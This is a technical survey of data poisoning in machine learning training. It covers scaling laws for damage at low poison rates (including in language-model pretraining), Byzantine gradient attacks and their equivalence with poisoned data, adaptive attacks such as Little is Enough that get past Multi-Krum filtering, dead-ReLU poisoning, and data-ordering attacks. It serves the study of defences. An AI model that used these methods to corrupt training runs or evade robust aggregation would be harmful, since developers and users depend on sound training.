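Halder and colleagues prove that a true fractional exponent can arise from heavy-tailed data, in which rare, very large values contribute a noticeable share of the average. In a Pareto distribution with tail exponent q, the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q). For q = 2, one value in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100.

Suppose we estimate the mean of such data from a poisoned sample by first clipping every value at a cutoff τ. Clipping limits the harm from each poisoned value but discards part of the rare, large clean values. For q = 2 and a smallest value of 1, the true mean is 2, and clipping lowers the estimate by 1/τ. An attacker who places the poisoned values at −τ lowers it by roughly another ετ. The sum of the two errors is smallest at τ = 1/√ε.

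When the poison rate ε falls by a factor of 100, from 1% to 0.01%, the best cutoff rises from 10 to 100 and each error falls only by a factor of 10, from about 0.1 to about 0.01. Excess risk grows with the square of the error, so it falls by a factor of 100 rather than the 10,000 the quadratic law would give.

More generally, let the clipping error shrink like τ^(−β) as the cutoff rises, and let the error from poison grow like ετ^γ. The two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the excess risk is then proportional to

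ε^(2β/(β+γ))

For a Pareto tail, β = q − 1. Lighter tails have a larger β, which brings the exponent closer to 2.

The effect requires both a heavy tail and a cutoff that changes with ε. If the cutoff and the poison were fixed, the shift caused by the poison would again be proportional to ε. The attacker in the example also adapts, placing the poisoned values at the cutoff, so they become more extreme as ε falls. This violates the quadratic law's condition that the poison stay the same as its share changes.

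### A regression model with two exponents

Halder and colleagues solve a linear regression with P parameters and D training examples to find out how the amount of data affects the exponent. Each example involves a single parameter, chosen at random, so the problem splits into P separate one-parameter regressions. The sizes of the clean examples have a Pareto tail with exponent q, and the clean labels contain no noise. The model clips each example's contribution at τ, and they use the τ that minimises the clean loss. Poisoned examples have ordinary inputs, but their labels are wrong by an amount proportional to τ and small enough to escape clipping.

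Suppose there are ten examples per parameter and ε = 1%. About 90% of the parameters then receive no poisoned example at all. A parameter that does receive one has only about ten clean examples to outweigh it, so its value moves by an amount of order τ and its excess loss is of order τ². Averaged over all parameters, this contributes a term proportional to ετ². Clipping distorts a share of about τ^(−q) of the clean examples, and each can noticeably change the estimate of its parameter. The total damage is

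Kτ^(−q) + K′ετ²

where K and K′ do not depend on ε or τ. The best cutoff is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), which gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

Now suppose there are 10,000 examples per parameter. Each parameter receives about 100 poisoned examples and 9,900 clean ones. Every parameter is affected, but the clean examples dilute the poison, so the shift is only of order ετ. The clipping error also averages out, to order τ^(−(q−1)). Both errors now shift every parameter, so they add up before squaring:

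(Kτ^(−(q−1)) + K′ετ)²

with different constants K and K′. This is the same balance as in the estimate of a mean, and the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, damage scales as ε^½ if parameters and data grow together, and as ε if data is ample. Cutting the poison rate ε a hundredfold therefore reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Under the quadratic law, the same cut would reduce it 10,000-fold.

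| Tail exponent q | Exponent, P and D grow together | Exponent, ample data | Reduction from a hundredfold cut in ε, P and D grow together | Same cut, ample data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 7-fold | 22-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 22-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Very large | near 1 | near 2 | almost 100-fold | almost 10,000-fold |

The last row shows that scarce data, like heavy tails, can prevent the quadratic law from holding. When examples are scarce, a lower poison rate reduces the number of affected parameters but not the harm to each, so the exponent stays below 1 even for very light tails. Scarce data gives a smaller exponent than ample data unless the tails are extremely heavy, with q below about 1.24, in which case ample data gives the smaller exponent.

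Simulations with q between 1.5 and 4 matched both formulas. At q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as the number of parameters per example increased.

The two limits do not commute. If the data per parameter, D/P, grows without bound first, every parameter receives plenty of poison however small ε then becomes, but if P/D stays fixed while ε shrinks, most parameters eventually receive none. A real model has a fixed P/D, so in this picture the ample-data exponent applies only while ε is above roughly P/D.

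This change matters when extrapolating to lower poison rates. Suppose q = 2, the change happens at ε = 0.1%, and perplexity is 1% higher there. Extending the ample-data law down to ε = 0.001% predicts a rise of 0.01%, but the other law predicts 0.1%. Halder and colleagues expect a similar change in language models, but nobody knows where it occurs, because it depends on effective values of P and D that may differ greatly from the raw counts of parameters and tokens.

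### Training time as a cutoff

Ordinary pretraining has no cutoff that depends on the poison rate, but Halder and colleagues propose that the length of training has a similar effect. They approximate the loss as a convex quadratic function late in training, when the parameters move little.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) tests this kind of approximation in pretraining. It uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs depended linearly on its parameters. This curvature is never negative, so the approximate loss cannot fall without limit. Halder and colleagues report that the approximation predicts training loss over windows of up to 10% of training.

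Let T be the training time since the start of the stretch, measured as the sum of the learning rates over its steps. In a direction with curvature λ, training covers a share 1 − e^(−λT) of the distance to the clean optimum. A constant push of strength 1 from the poisoned gradients shifts the parameters by

(1 − e^(−λT))/λ

| Curvature λ | Clean distance covered at T = 100 | Poison shift at T = 100 | Poison shift at T = 10,000 | Eventual poison shift |
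|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | about 100 | 6,300 | 10,000 |

The model learns the steep directions first, and the poison shift in them soon stops growing. In flat directions the clean gradient only weakly opposes the shift, so it keeps growing. By time T, directions with 1/λ below T have mostly converged, while the others have barely started to. Increasing T therefore resembles raising τ, because the model learns more of the clean data but the poison also gains influence.

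The difference in clean loss between the poisoned and clean runs then has four parts:

| Part | Where it comes from | Power of ε | With more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited shift | Poison from before this stretch has already moved the parameters, and the held-out loss has a slope at the training optimum | ε | Shrinks |
| Training–evaluation gap | New poison moves the parameters along that same slope | ε | Grows |
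| Unfinished learning | Poison moves parameters that have not yet reached their clean optimum | ε | Shrinks |
| Poison alone | The held-out loss curves upwards around its minimum | ε² | Grows |

Halder and colleagues argue that in larger models the training–evaluation gap is small, and a linear part shrinks while the quadratic part grows. If unfinished learning is the main linear part, the two are equal at a crossover time proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), where β is the rate at which the unlearned clean error falls with T and γ is the rate at which the poison's influence grows. The damage at that time is proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)), the same formula as for the cutoff on heavy-tailed data. If the inherited shift is the main linear part instead, the argument has the same form with a different exponent.

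Halder and colleagues argue that the training–evaluation gap dominates in smaller models. Both the gap and the quadratic part grow with T, and when they are equal the damage does not depend on ε, so the exponent a is zero. They use the two cases to explain why a rises during training in larger models and falls in smaller ones.

The problem with this explanation is that both crossover exponents pair each poison rate with its own training time, which is longer for lower rates, while the experiments compare poison rates at the same training time. With T fixed, the four parts add up to one term in ε and one in ε², so if both are positive, the exponent between nearby poison rates must lie between 1 and 2. This fits the rise above 1 in larger models without requiring a true fractional law. It does not explain a fall below 1 in smaller models, though saturation could, as it does in the one-parameter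 model with large inputs.

### Evidence for the training-time account

A fractional exponent from training time requires a heavy tail in 1/λ, so the model must have many nearly flat directions. Halder and colleagues looked for this tail in a clean model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. They measured its Gauss–Newton curvature after applying Adam's rescaling of each parameter. The share of directions with curvature below x appeared to be proportional to x^α, with α about 0.30 to 0.33. At α = 0.3, making x a thousand times smaller reduces the number of directions with curvature below x only eightfold.

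To check whether the tail follows a power law, the researchers compared two smoothed estimates of its slope. At low curvature, the ratio of the estimates should approach 1 for a power law with α below 1, and 2 for a tail that falls faster than any power. The ratio dropped from 1.47 at 10⁻⁵ of the largest curvature to 1.14–1.15 at about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and to 1.01–1.06 at 2 × 10⁻⁸, where the estimated error exceeds the researchers' tolerance. The measurements favour a power law, but those within the error limits span only a factor of about 16 in curvature. The measurements also come from a single checkpoint of a model not among the five in the poisoning experiments.

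For the rest of the account, Halder and colleagues assume that the unlearned clean error, the sensitivity of the held-out loss and the poison's influence all follow power laws in the flat directions, and that β is larger than γ. They also treat Adam's rescaling as fixed during the late stretch and assume that momentum changes only the speed of training. They derive the exponents from these assumptions and present the result as a plausible mechanism, without claiming it is the only possible explanation.

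They also assume that their training runs have about the same length as the crossover time, which they cannot set or calculate directly. Their simplest choices for the unmeasured quantities give

a = 2 − 2/(2 + α)

With the measured α, this is about 1.13 or 1.14. Under the same choices, cutting ε a hundredfold makes the crossover time more than 50 times longer. Runs of equal length therefore can't all end near the crossover if their poison rates differ widely.

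### Comparison with laws based on data quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, offer a simpler description, in which poor data acts like a smaller dataset. They start from the Chinchilla law, a widely used formula for the loss of a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens, and add a data-quality factor Q:

loss = A/N^p + B/(D^r Q^s) + E

The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If a share ε of the data is corrupted, Q = 1 − ε, and the increase in loss is

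(B/D^r) × [(1 − ε)^(−s) − 1]

For small ε this is approximately sεB/D^r. The damage is therefore linear in the corruption rate, and the exponent does not drift during training.

Subramanyam and colleagues trained eight-layer language models on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4. They tested seven corruption rates between 0% and 50% of the text samples, replacing half the tokens in each corrupted sample with random ones. They ran each setting three times, for 63 runs in total. The fit gave r ≈ 0.396 and s ≈ 0.401. Under this fit, 10% corruption raises the loss by about 0.042 with 100 million tokens and by 0.007 with 10 billion.

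They interpret an s below 1 as robustness to moderate noise, since simple theories predict stronger effects. For example, randomly flipping 10% of the labels in a two-class problem should reduce the effective amount of data by 36%. But r and s are almost equal in the language-model fit, so D^r Q^s is close to (DQ)^r, and a dataset with 10% corrupted samples has about the same predicted loss as a clean dataset that is 10% smaller. The corrupted samples were nearly worthless, but they did little harm beyond replacing clean ones. In a separate experiment on English–German translation, s was only about 0.7 times r, which suggests that the corrupted samples there still had some value.

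In Halder and colleagues' runs, each poisoned model trains on the same total number of tokens as its clean counterpart, so poison also replaces clean text. Losing that text causes damage roughly proportional to ε, which may be one reason why a starts near 1.

The two accounts differ on the effect of more training. In the data-quality law, damage at a fixed corruption rate shrinks as D grows, while in Halder and colleagues' account, two of the four parts grow with training time. The type of corruption is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since one of the two poisons Halder and colleagues used also consists of random text. Another difference is that Subramanyam and colleagues compared finished runs on datasets of different sizes, while Halder and colleagues also followed individual runs through successive checkpoints.

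The data-quality law also leaves out any interaction between corruption and model size. Subramanyam and colleagues used one model size for each task, so they could not have detected the increase in a and C with size that Halder and colleagues report. The lowest nonzero corruption rate Subramanyam and colleagues tested was 10%, so the linear law at small ε comes from their chosen formula, not from measurements at small ε.

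Comparisons at a single poison rate cannot determine the exponent relating damage to the rate. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) compares GPT-2 language models trained on web text containing 5% random noise with a baseline trained on clean text. Both a linear and a quadratic law could fit the damage measured at 5%, but at 0.05% the damage would be one hundredth as large under the quadratic law as under the linear one.

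## Slowdown, stalling and divergence

Clean and poisoned runs can usefully be compared after the same amount of training while both are still improving, but poison can also slow a run, stall it or raise the clean loss. At each step, the outcome depends mainly on the angle between the clean gradient and the average gradient over clean and poisoned examples.

### How the angle decides the outcome

When the learning rate is small, a step lowers the clean loss by about η times the dot product of the two gradients, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing this by the improvement from a step on clean data alone gives the relative progress:

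progress = (1 − ε) + ε × r × c

The effect of poisoning on the clean loss depends on the product rc, where r is the length of the average poisoned gradient divided by the length of the clean gradient, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. When rc is between 0 and 1, training is slower than on clean data. When rc is 0, the average poisoned gradient is at right angles to the clean gradient and training stalls. When rc is negative, the clean loss rises.

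If the poisoned gradients point directly against the clean ones (c = −1), they must be about 50 times as long as the clean gradients to halve the speed at a poison rate of 1%. At 20%, they need to be only four times as long to stop progress.

The formula ignores the effect of curvature. On a bowl-shaped loss, a step at right angles to the gradient ends slightly further from the minimum, just as moving along a tangent to a circle takes you further from its centre. The table gives the distance from the minimum after 100 steps, starting at a distance of 1, with curvature 1 in every direction and η = 0.1. The average gradient always has the same length as the clean one, and only the angle between them varies.

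| Angle | Distance multiplied at each step by | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.900 | 0.00003 |
| 84° | 0.995 | 0.58 |
| 90° | 1.005 | 1.64 |
| 180° | 1.100 | 13,781 |

An attacker who fixes the poison before training cannot keep the average gradient at a right angle forever. Fixed data gives a fixed training loss function, and gradient descent on the full dataset lowers that loss at every step if the steps are small enough. The run therefore cannot circle the minimum, because it would have to return to an earlier point, where the training loss is higher. The clean loss cannot diverge either, because it is at most the training loss divided by 1 − ε, and the training loss never rises above its starting value.

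Fixed poison can therefore slow a run or lead it to a bad end point. It can make the clean loss grow without bound only if the steps are too large, for example because η is above the curvature limit. This restriction does not apply to an attacker who changes the poison at every step, because the training loss then keeps changing.

### Why one free gradient defeats plain averaging

In shared training, a server sends the current parameters to several participants, and each returns a gradient computed on its own data. The server usually averages the gradients and uses the result to update the parameters. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single dishonest participant can make this average equal to any vector.

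A single attacker can set the average gradient to any value by working out which gradient, added to the honest ones, produces that average, and submitting it. For example, if nine honest participants submit a gradient of 1 for some parameter, the attacker can submit −19. The average is then −1 instead of 1, so the server takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction. Adding honest participants doesn't prevent this, because with 999 of them the attacker can submit −1,999 and get the same average. The attacker can also control any weighted sum that gives its gradient a nonzero weight. The server could set that weight to zero, but only if it knew which participant was dishonest.

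### Which gradients data can produce

Someone who supplies data chooses an example but not its gradient, which the model determines. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, while even a small image classifier may have more than a million parameters, so almost none of the possible gradients can come from a single picture.

How much this matters depends on the model. In linear regression with no limits on inputs or labels, data can produce any gradient. Lu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can move the end point anywhere at any poison rate above zero. Logistic regression is harder to move. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at weights w, and the clean gradient there has a positive component along w, so that the clean data would shrink the weights. The poison must push outwards to balance this. An example's outward push is

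t/(1 + eᵗ)

where t is the score the model gives to the example's label. A larger input raises t, but the model then classifies the example with more confidence and its gradient fades. The push never exceeds about 0.28. The gradients can therefore balance only if

ε/(1 − ε) ≥ (w · clean gradient at w)/0.28

If the dot product is 0.028, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, a poison rate of about 9%. Below that rate, no poisoned dataset can make w the end point. With ten classes, the limit on the push rises to about 1.1. For neural networks, the same calculation gives a minimum poison rate for a chosen end point, but exceeding it does not guarantee that suitable poisoned data exist.

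The outward push on the weights is limited, but a confidently misclassified example pulls them inwards with a force that grows with the size of its input, so data can still cause very large steps.

An attacker who can only add training data can do much less damage than one who can change the parameters directly. Lu and colleagues compared the two attacks on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. Adding three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones moved the parameter vector by 74% of its original length but cut accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Overwriting the parameters directly moved the vector by at most 50% of its length, but in a much more harmful direction, and cut accuracy by almost 25 points.

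### When data and gradients are equally powerful

For some models, an attacker who can only poison data can make training end anywhere that an attacker who sends arbitrary gradients could. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved this for personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model and a server keeps a global one. Training minimises each user's loss on their own data plus a penalty for the distance between the local and global models. Each user sends the server the gradient of their penalty with respect to the global model.

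The theorem states that a user can steer the global model to a target by submitting gradients if and only if the user can bring it as close as desired to the same target by supplying data. It assumes the following:

- Every user's loss is convex, and the learning rate is constant.
- The penalty is the distance between the models, a smoothed version of it, or its square.
- The attacker's gradients settle down to a limit.
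- A user who supplies enough honest data gets a local model arbitrarily close to the one that labelled the data, whatever the other users supply.

The last condition matters most. Suppose the penalty is half the squared distance, and nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1. The attacker wants a global model of 0. At 0, the honest users' gradients add up to −9, so the attacker must contribute +9. A user with a local model of −9 would report that gradient. The attacker can get such a local model by supplying enough examples labelled by a model with θ = −9.

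Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition, but deep networks generally do not. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its outputs, so no amount of data can determine a unique set of parameters. The theorem can still apply if only the last layer is trainable. It sets no limit on the amount of poisoned data, and it covers only attacks that converge, so it does not show that poisoned data can match malicious gradients in slowing a run or making it diverge.

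In an experiment on handwritten digits, ten honest users had 6,000 images each. An attacker with 2,000 images, about 3% of the total, made a linear classifier label every digit as the next one up. Some of the attacker's images had pixel values outside the valid range, and an attack restricted to valid images needed far more of them. Training also penalized the distance between each user's local model and the global model. Squaring that distance makes a user's pull on the global model grow as the local model gets further away. The gradient attack failed when the penalty used the unsquared distance, which limits every user's pull to the same maximum.

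Impossibility results for gradient attacks also apply to data poisoning because of the equivalence between the two. If two of ten users supply poisoned data, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest users' average will be less than a quarter of the largest disagreement between honest users.

### Renewing the poison at every step

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Wassim Bouaziz, Nicolas Usunier and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi tested how far data poisoning can match gradient attacks on neural networks. They trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, four times per setting, at the learning rate that worked best without poison. At every step, the attacker knew the current weights and the optimiser but could not see the clean batch. The attacker estimated the batch's gradient from a separate set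 of similar images, then added poisoned images with valid pixel values to the batch.

The attacker pursued one of three aims:

- Gradient ascent: make the average gradient point in the opposite direction to the clean one.
- Orthogonal gradient: put the average gradient at right angles to the clean one.
- Little is Enough: submit the clean gradient with every coordinate shifted by some multiple of its standard deviation across clean examples.

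When the attacker could submit gradients directly and the learner used plain averaging, all three attacks kept accuracy at about 10%, the level of random guessing, even at a poison rate of 1%. This happened with both SGD and Adam.

Poisoned images did less damage. With SGD and 1% poison, the gradient-ascent and orthogonal attacks slowed training slightly at most, but the Little is Enough attack made three of the four runs diverge. This may be because Little is Enough targets both the length and direction of the poisoned gradient, while the other two target only its direction. At 1% poison, a poisoned gradient must be very long to have much effect.

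With Adam, none of the attacks on this network caused a collapse, but all of them made validation accuracy peak at a later epoch. The table gives that epoch, with the peak accuracy in brackets.

| Poison rate | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) |
| 1% | 5 (66.4%) | 5 (66.4%) | 6 (66.3%) |
| 5% | 7 (66.5%) | 7 (65.3%) | 7 (66.3%) |
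| 10% | 19 (63.6%) | 14 (63.9%) | 10 (65.7%) |
| 20% | 34 (61.2%) | 17 (62.5%) | 22 (62.1%) |

The largest delay, from epoch 4 to epoch 34, comes from the gradient-ascent attack at 20%. The attacker added images to each batch without removing any, so a shortage of clean data cannot explain the delay. But the table lists when each run peaked, not when it reached a given accuracy. The clean network probably began to overfit after epoch 4, and a run that learned more slowly would also begin to overfit later.

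Adam did not always prevent a collapse when Bouaziz and colleagues trained small vision transformers on poisoned data. The gradient-ascent and orthogonal attacks made the models useless at high enough poison rates, while the Little is Enough attack only slowed their learning.

### Why Adam slows where SGD diverges

If poisoned data moves a network to a region where the loss is steeper, the next gradients are larger, so SGD takes larger steps. Adam breaks this feedback by rescaling each step.

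Suppose an attacker reverses the sign of the average gradient at every step while training one parameter with clean loss ½θ², starting at θ = 1 with η = 0.01. Under SGD, θ grows by 1% per step and reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. Under Adam, θ grows by about 0.01 per step and reaches about 11, which still raises the clean loss from 0.5 to about 60. Adam limits the size of each step but doesn't correct its direction, which is why directly submitted gradients ruined the Adam runs too. The poisoned images apparently could not keep the average gradient pointing the wrong way for long enough.

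Adam can also slow down when the poison does not oppose the clean gradient on average. Suppose a parameter has a steady clean gradient of 1, and poison alternately adds 10 and subtracts 10. The average gradient is about 1, but its root mean square is about 10, so Adam's typical progress per step falls from η to about 0.1η. SGD would swing back and forth but make the same average progress as it would without the poison. The experiments do not show how much of the delay under Adam came from this effect.

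### How much depends on seeing the weights

The main objection to these results is that few attackers could see the current weights and supply new poison at every step. Someone who posts pictures on the web for others to collect can do neither. A participant in shared training does receive the weights, but can often submit gradients directly and so does not need this weaker attack. The attack is most plausible where users can inspect a model that keeps learning from their data but cannot interfere with the training process itself. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their setting as a worst case that is impractical for now. The three diverging runs therefore show that valid images can produce destructive gradients, but provide little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

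Attacks that fix the poison in advance have usually done much less damage. Besides the 1.1-point drop in accuracy on handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues cite a 5.5-point drop for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the same share of poison.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (*Let the Neurons Die*, 2026) report a larger effect from a small amount of fixed poison. They added 200 synthetic images, all with the same label, to 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They shuffled the data and trained a fully connected network from initial weights the attacker did not control. After five epochs, accuracy was about 86–88% in most conditions, compared with about 96% without poison.

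The attack targets ReLU units. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, its output is always zero and no gradient passes through it, so it may never recover. Such a unit can stall without any opposing gradient, because the clean examples no longer affect its weights. (Li and colleagues also slowed training slightly by changing only the order of the clean examples.)

Li and colleagues made the poison in two ways and tested each method with each of the ten labels. Accuracy was still low after five epochs in nine of the ten conditions with one method and eight with the other. In some conditions, accuracy returned almost to normal within a single epoch. Adding 2,000 images spread across all ten labels did less lasting harm than adding 200 with one label. A loss of nine or ten points is about what would result from failing to recognise one digit, so the poison may have blocked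 the learning of one class without slowing the rest. Each condition was run only once, on an easy dataset, and five epochs are too few to tell whether the damage is permanent.

### Robust averaging

A server can replace the plain average with a rule that ignores outliers. Blanchard and colleagues require such a rule to keep the expected update within a certain angle of the true gradient. In the progress formula, this means relative progress must stay above some positive number whatever the attackers submit.

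The Krum rule scores each of the n submitted gradients by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of attackers the rule should tolerate. The server then uses the gradient with the lowest score. The score uses only near neighbours because, if it included all distances, several attackers could submit remote gradients to shift the centre of the group, and another could submit a gradient at the new centre and have it selected.

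With n participants and f attackers, Krum's guarantee holds if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest gradients are not too noisy. For ten participants and one attacker, the typical length of the noise must be less than about 21% of the length of the true gradient. At 10%, Krum guarantees at least 52% of normal progress. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks but the noise usually doesn't. When the gradient becomes ten times shorter, each participant needs a batch 100 times larger to keep the same guarantee. Krum also compares every pair of gradients, so for 1,000 gradients it computes about half a million distances at each step.

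Bouaziz and colleagues used Multi-Krum, which averages many low-scoring gradients instead of picking one, and set it to tolerate 10% poison. The table gives the best validation accuracy when the attacker submitted gradients directly, and the share of poisoned examples that Multi-Krum accepted when the attacker submitted images.

| Attack | Measure | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
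| Gradient ascent | Accuracy, gradients | 65.1% | 63.2% | 33.7% | 10.1% |
| | Images let through | 0 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Orthogonal gradient | Accuracy, gradients | 65.1% | 65.3% | 65.9% | 10.0% |
| | Images let through | 0 | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| Little is Enough | Accuracy, gradients | 41.7% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| | Images let through | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

Multi-Krum stopped most of the crude attacks below its limit but slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. Little is Enough got through because clean gradients differ so much from one another. If the clean gradients have total variance s², the squared distance between two of them averages 2s². A gradient shifted from the clean average by z standard deviations in every coordinate has an average squared distance of only (1 + z²)s² from a clean gradient, and almost none from other copies of itself. When z is below 1, the poisoned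 gradient is therefore closer to the other gradients, on average, than a clean gradient is.

This shift is small but always points the same way. Suppose each batch has 100 gradients, and 10% of them are poisoned with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations (z = 0.5). The poison then moves each average by 0.05 standard deviations, less than the random error of about 0.1. Over 100 steps, the random errors partly cancel and add up to about 1 standard deviation, while the poison adds up to 5. However, poison that got through the filter did not always succeed. Little is Enough images sharply reduced accuracy at a 5% poisoning rate, but Multi-Krum made the model more robust overall.

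Even a well-designed rule cannot avoid all slowdown. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, study n participants, of whom f have entirely poisoned data. They prove that in the worst case, any method based on stochastic gradients leaves an error of order

(f/n) × ζ²/μ

where ζ² measures how much the honest participants' average gradients differ from one another. The constant μ plays the role of the smallest curvature: the squared length of the gradient must be at least 2μ times the excess loss. To come within v of this error, training needs a number of steps of order

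[(1 + f)/n] × σ²/(μv) + (L/μ) × log(Q₀/v)

Here σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, L is an upper limit on the curvature and Q₀ is the initial excess loss. The left-hand term comes from noise in the honest gradients. With 100 participants, it is ten times as large when nine are poisoned as when none are. The other term does not depend on f, so poisoning causes little of this slowdown when the honest gradients have almost no noise.

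A robust method comes close to these limits even when the attackers can submit arbitrary gradients. It combines momentum with a trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each coordinate before averaging. Its noise term is larger by a factor of L/μ, and it matches the lower bound when this ratio is small. For this class of problems, training can therefore be protected against gradient attacks almost as well as against data poisoning alone.

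### Clipping, added noise and early stopping

Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length C limits the poison's contribution to the average gradient to εC, where ε is the poisoned fraction. With C = 1 and ε = 1%, poison can stop progress only after the average clean gradient has shrunk to about 0.01. This happens about 0.01 from the minimum in a direction with curvature 1, but about 10 from it in a direction with curvature 0.001. Clipping therefore protects early training much better than it protects slow progress along flat directions.

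Language-model training usually clips the average gradient of the whole batch instead. This shortens a bad step without changing its direction, so it does not help a stalled run recover.

Hong and colleagues tested clipping individual gradients, with and without added random noise. In a linear classifier trained on four mislabelled examples for every ten clean ones, clipping reduced the share of accuracy lost from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack with the same amount of poison, and a tighter clipping limit raised the share of accuracy lost from 17.8% to 21.7%. Adding noise did not help further against either attack.

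Clipping worked better against targeted attacks that used a single poisoned example to retrain an existing model. On CIFAR-10, it cut the attacker's success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise gave about the same protection and reduced accuracy by 15%. On a dataset of shopping records, clipping alone cut the success rate from 47% to 9% and reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

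Attackers could overcome clipping by using more poisoned examples. On the shopping records, they still succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping limit, though the average number they needed rose from about one to about five. Strong noise cut their success rate to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to adding the same amount of noise throughout training, even as the gradients shrink. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch.

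Early stopping keeps the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so a run that diverges late loses only the training time after that epoch. It requires validation data that the attacker has not poisoned. Bouaziz and colleagues found that it limited the damage from the Little is Enough attack under SGD, but even the best saved weights were often much worse than those from a clean run. Early stopping cannot speed up a slowed run, and it can make the result worse if the stopping epoch is chosen from clean training. The clean network was at its best at epoch 4. Stopping the Adam run with 20% gradient-ascent poison at that epoch would have missed the 61.2% accuracy that the poisoned run reached 30 epochs later.

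## Data order and continuous data streams

Some attackers cannot alter any training examples but can choose their order. Every gradient then comes from clean data (ε = 0), and the training loss has the same minima as in a run without the attack, so the attack changes only the path the parameters take.

### Why SGD needs random sampling

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, show what happens to the standard convergence bound for SGD when the sampler favours some batches over others. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds L, then at some point within t steps the expected squared length of the full gradient g is at most

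(initial excess loss)/(ηt) + (ηL/2) × (mean squared length of the batch gradients) − (mean of g · b)

Here b is the sampler's bias, which is the expected batch gradient minus g. Random sampling makes b zero because every batch is equally likely. A long run with a small learning rate shrinks the other two terms but does not directly reduce the effect of the bias. If the sampler keeps picking batches whose gradients point against g, the bound no longer guarantees convergence.

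An attacker who only reorders the data has less freedom, because every epoch still includes each example once. Suppose SGD takes two steps from θ, on batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂, all measured at θ. The step on batch 1 moves the parameters by −ηg₁, which changes the gradient of batch 2 to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After both steps, the total movement is about

−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

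Swapping the batches changes the last term to η²H₁g₂ and leaves the rest unchanged. Order therefore matters only through a term proportional to η². An epoch contains one such term for every pair of batches, so the terms can add up over many steps.

Suppose a one-parameter model is trained on examples that all have input x = 1, with half of the labels 0 and half 2, so that the best θ is 1. Training starts at θ = 1 and uses 50 examples with label 0, then 50 with label 2. With η = 0.001, θ ends at 1.002, so the order hardly matters. With η = 0.1, it ends at 1.99, because the last 50 steps almost erase the effect of the first 50. If the examples came in random order at this larger η, θ would typically end within about 0.23 of 1.

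### Experiments with hostile orderings

Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to noisy data from y = 2x + 17. When they sorted the examples by error and used one per step, the slope and intercept kept oscillating around their best values. A tenfold higher learning rate made the intercept swing much more widely, while batches of four let the fit converge. They conclude that the weakness lies in the optimisation process, since it appears even in a model with two parameters.

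They also attacked classifiers of photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and news articles (AG News). Their attacker watches the data for one epoch, trains a stand-in model on it, and uses the stand-in's losses to sort the data in later epochs. One version of the attack reorders whole batches, and another regroups the examples into new batches. The table gives test accuracy for batches of 32, with the range over four ways of sorting.

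| Data | Random order | Whole batches sorted | Whole batches sorted, with new batches each epoch | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78–80% | 89–90% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51–54% | 72–75% | 18–31% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90–92% | 90–91% | 57–89% |

These figures come from the epoch with the lowest test loss in a single run. For the regrouped images, that was the epoch before the attack began, and accuracy in almost all later epochs was close to random guessing.

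The order itself probably caused little of the damage from sorting whole batches on the image datasets. In the main version of this attack, the model saw the same batches in every epoch, with the same random crops and rotations. It reached more than 99% accuracy on the training data, a sign of memorisation. When the researchers drew new batches and new crops each epoch but still sorted the batches, accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

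Regrouping does more harm because a batch of examples with similar losses can have a gradient far from the full one. Shumailov and colleagues derive a condition for one parameter, assuming normally distributed gradients with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and curvatures between m and M. Sorting the gradients from high to low is certain to increase the order-dependent term if

σ/μ ≥ √π × (M/m − 1)

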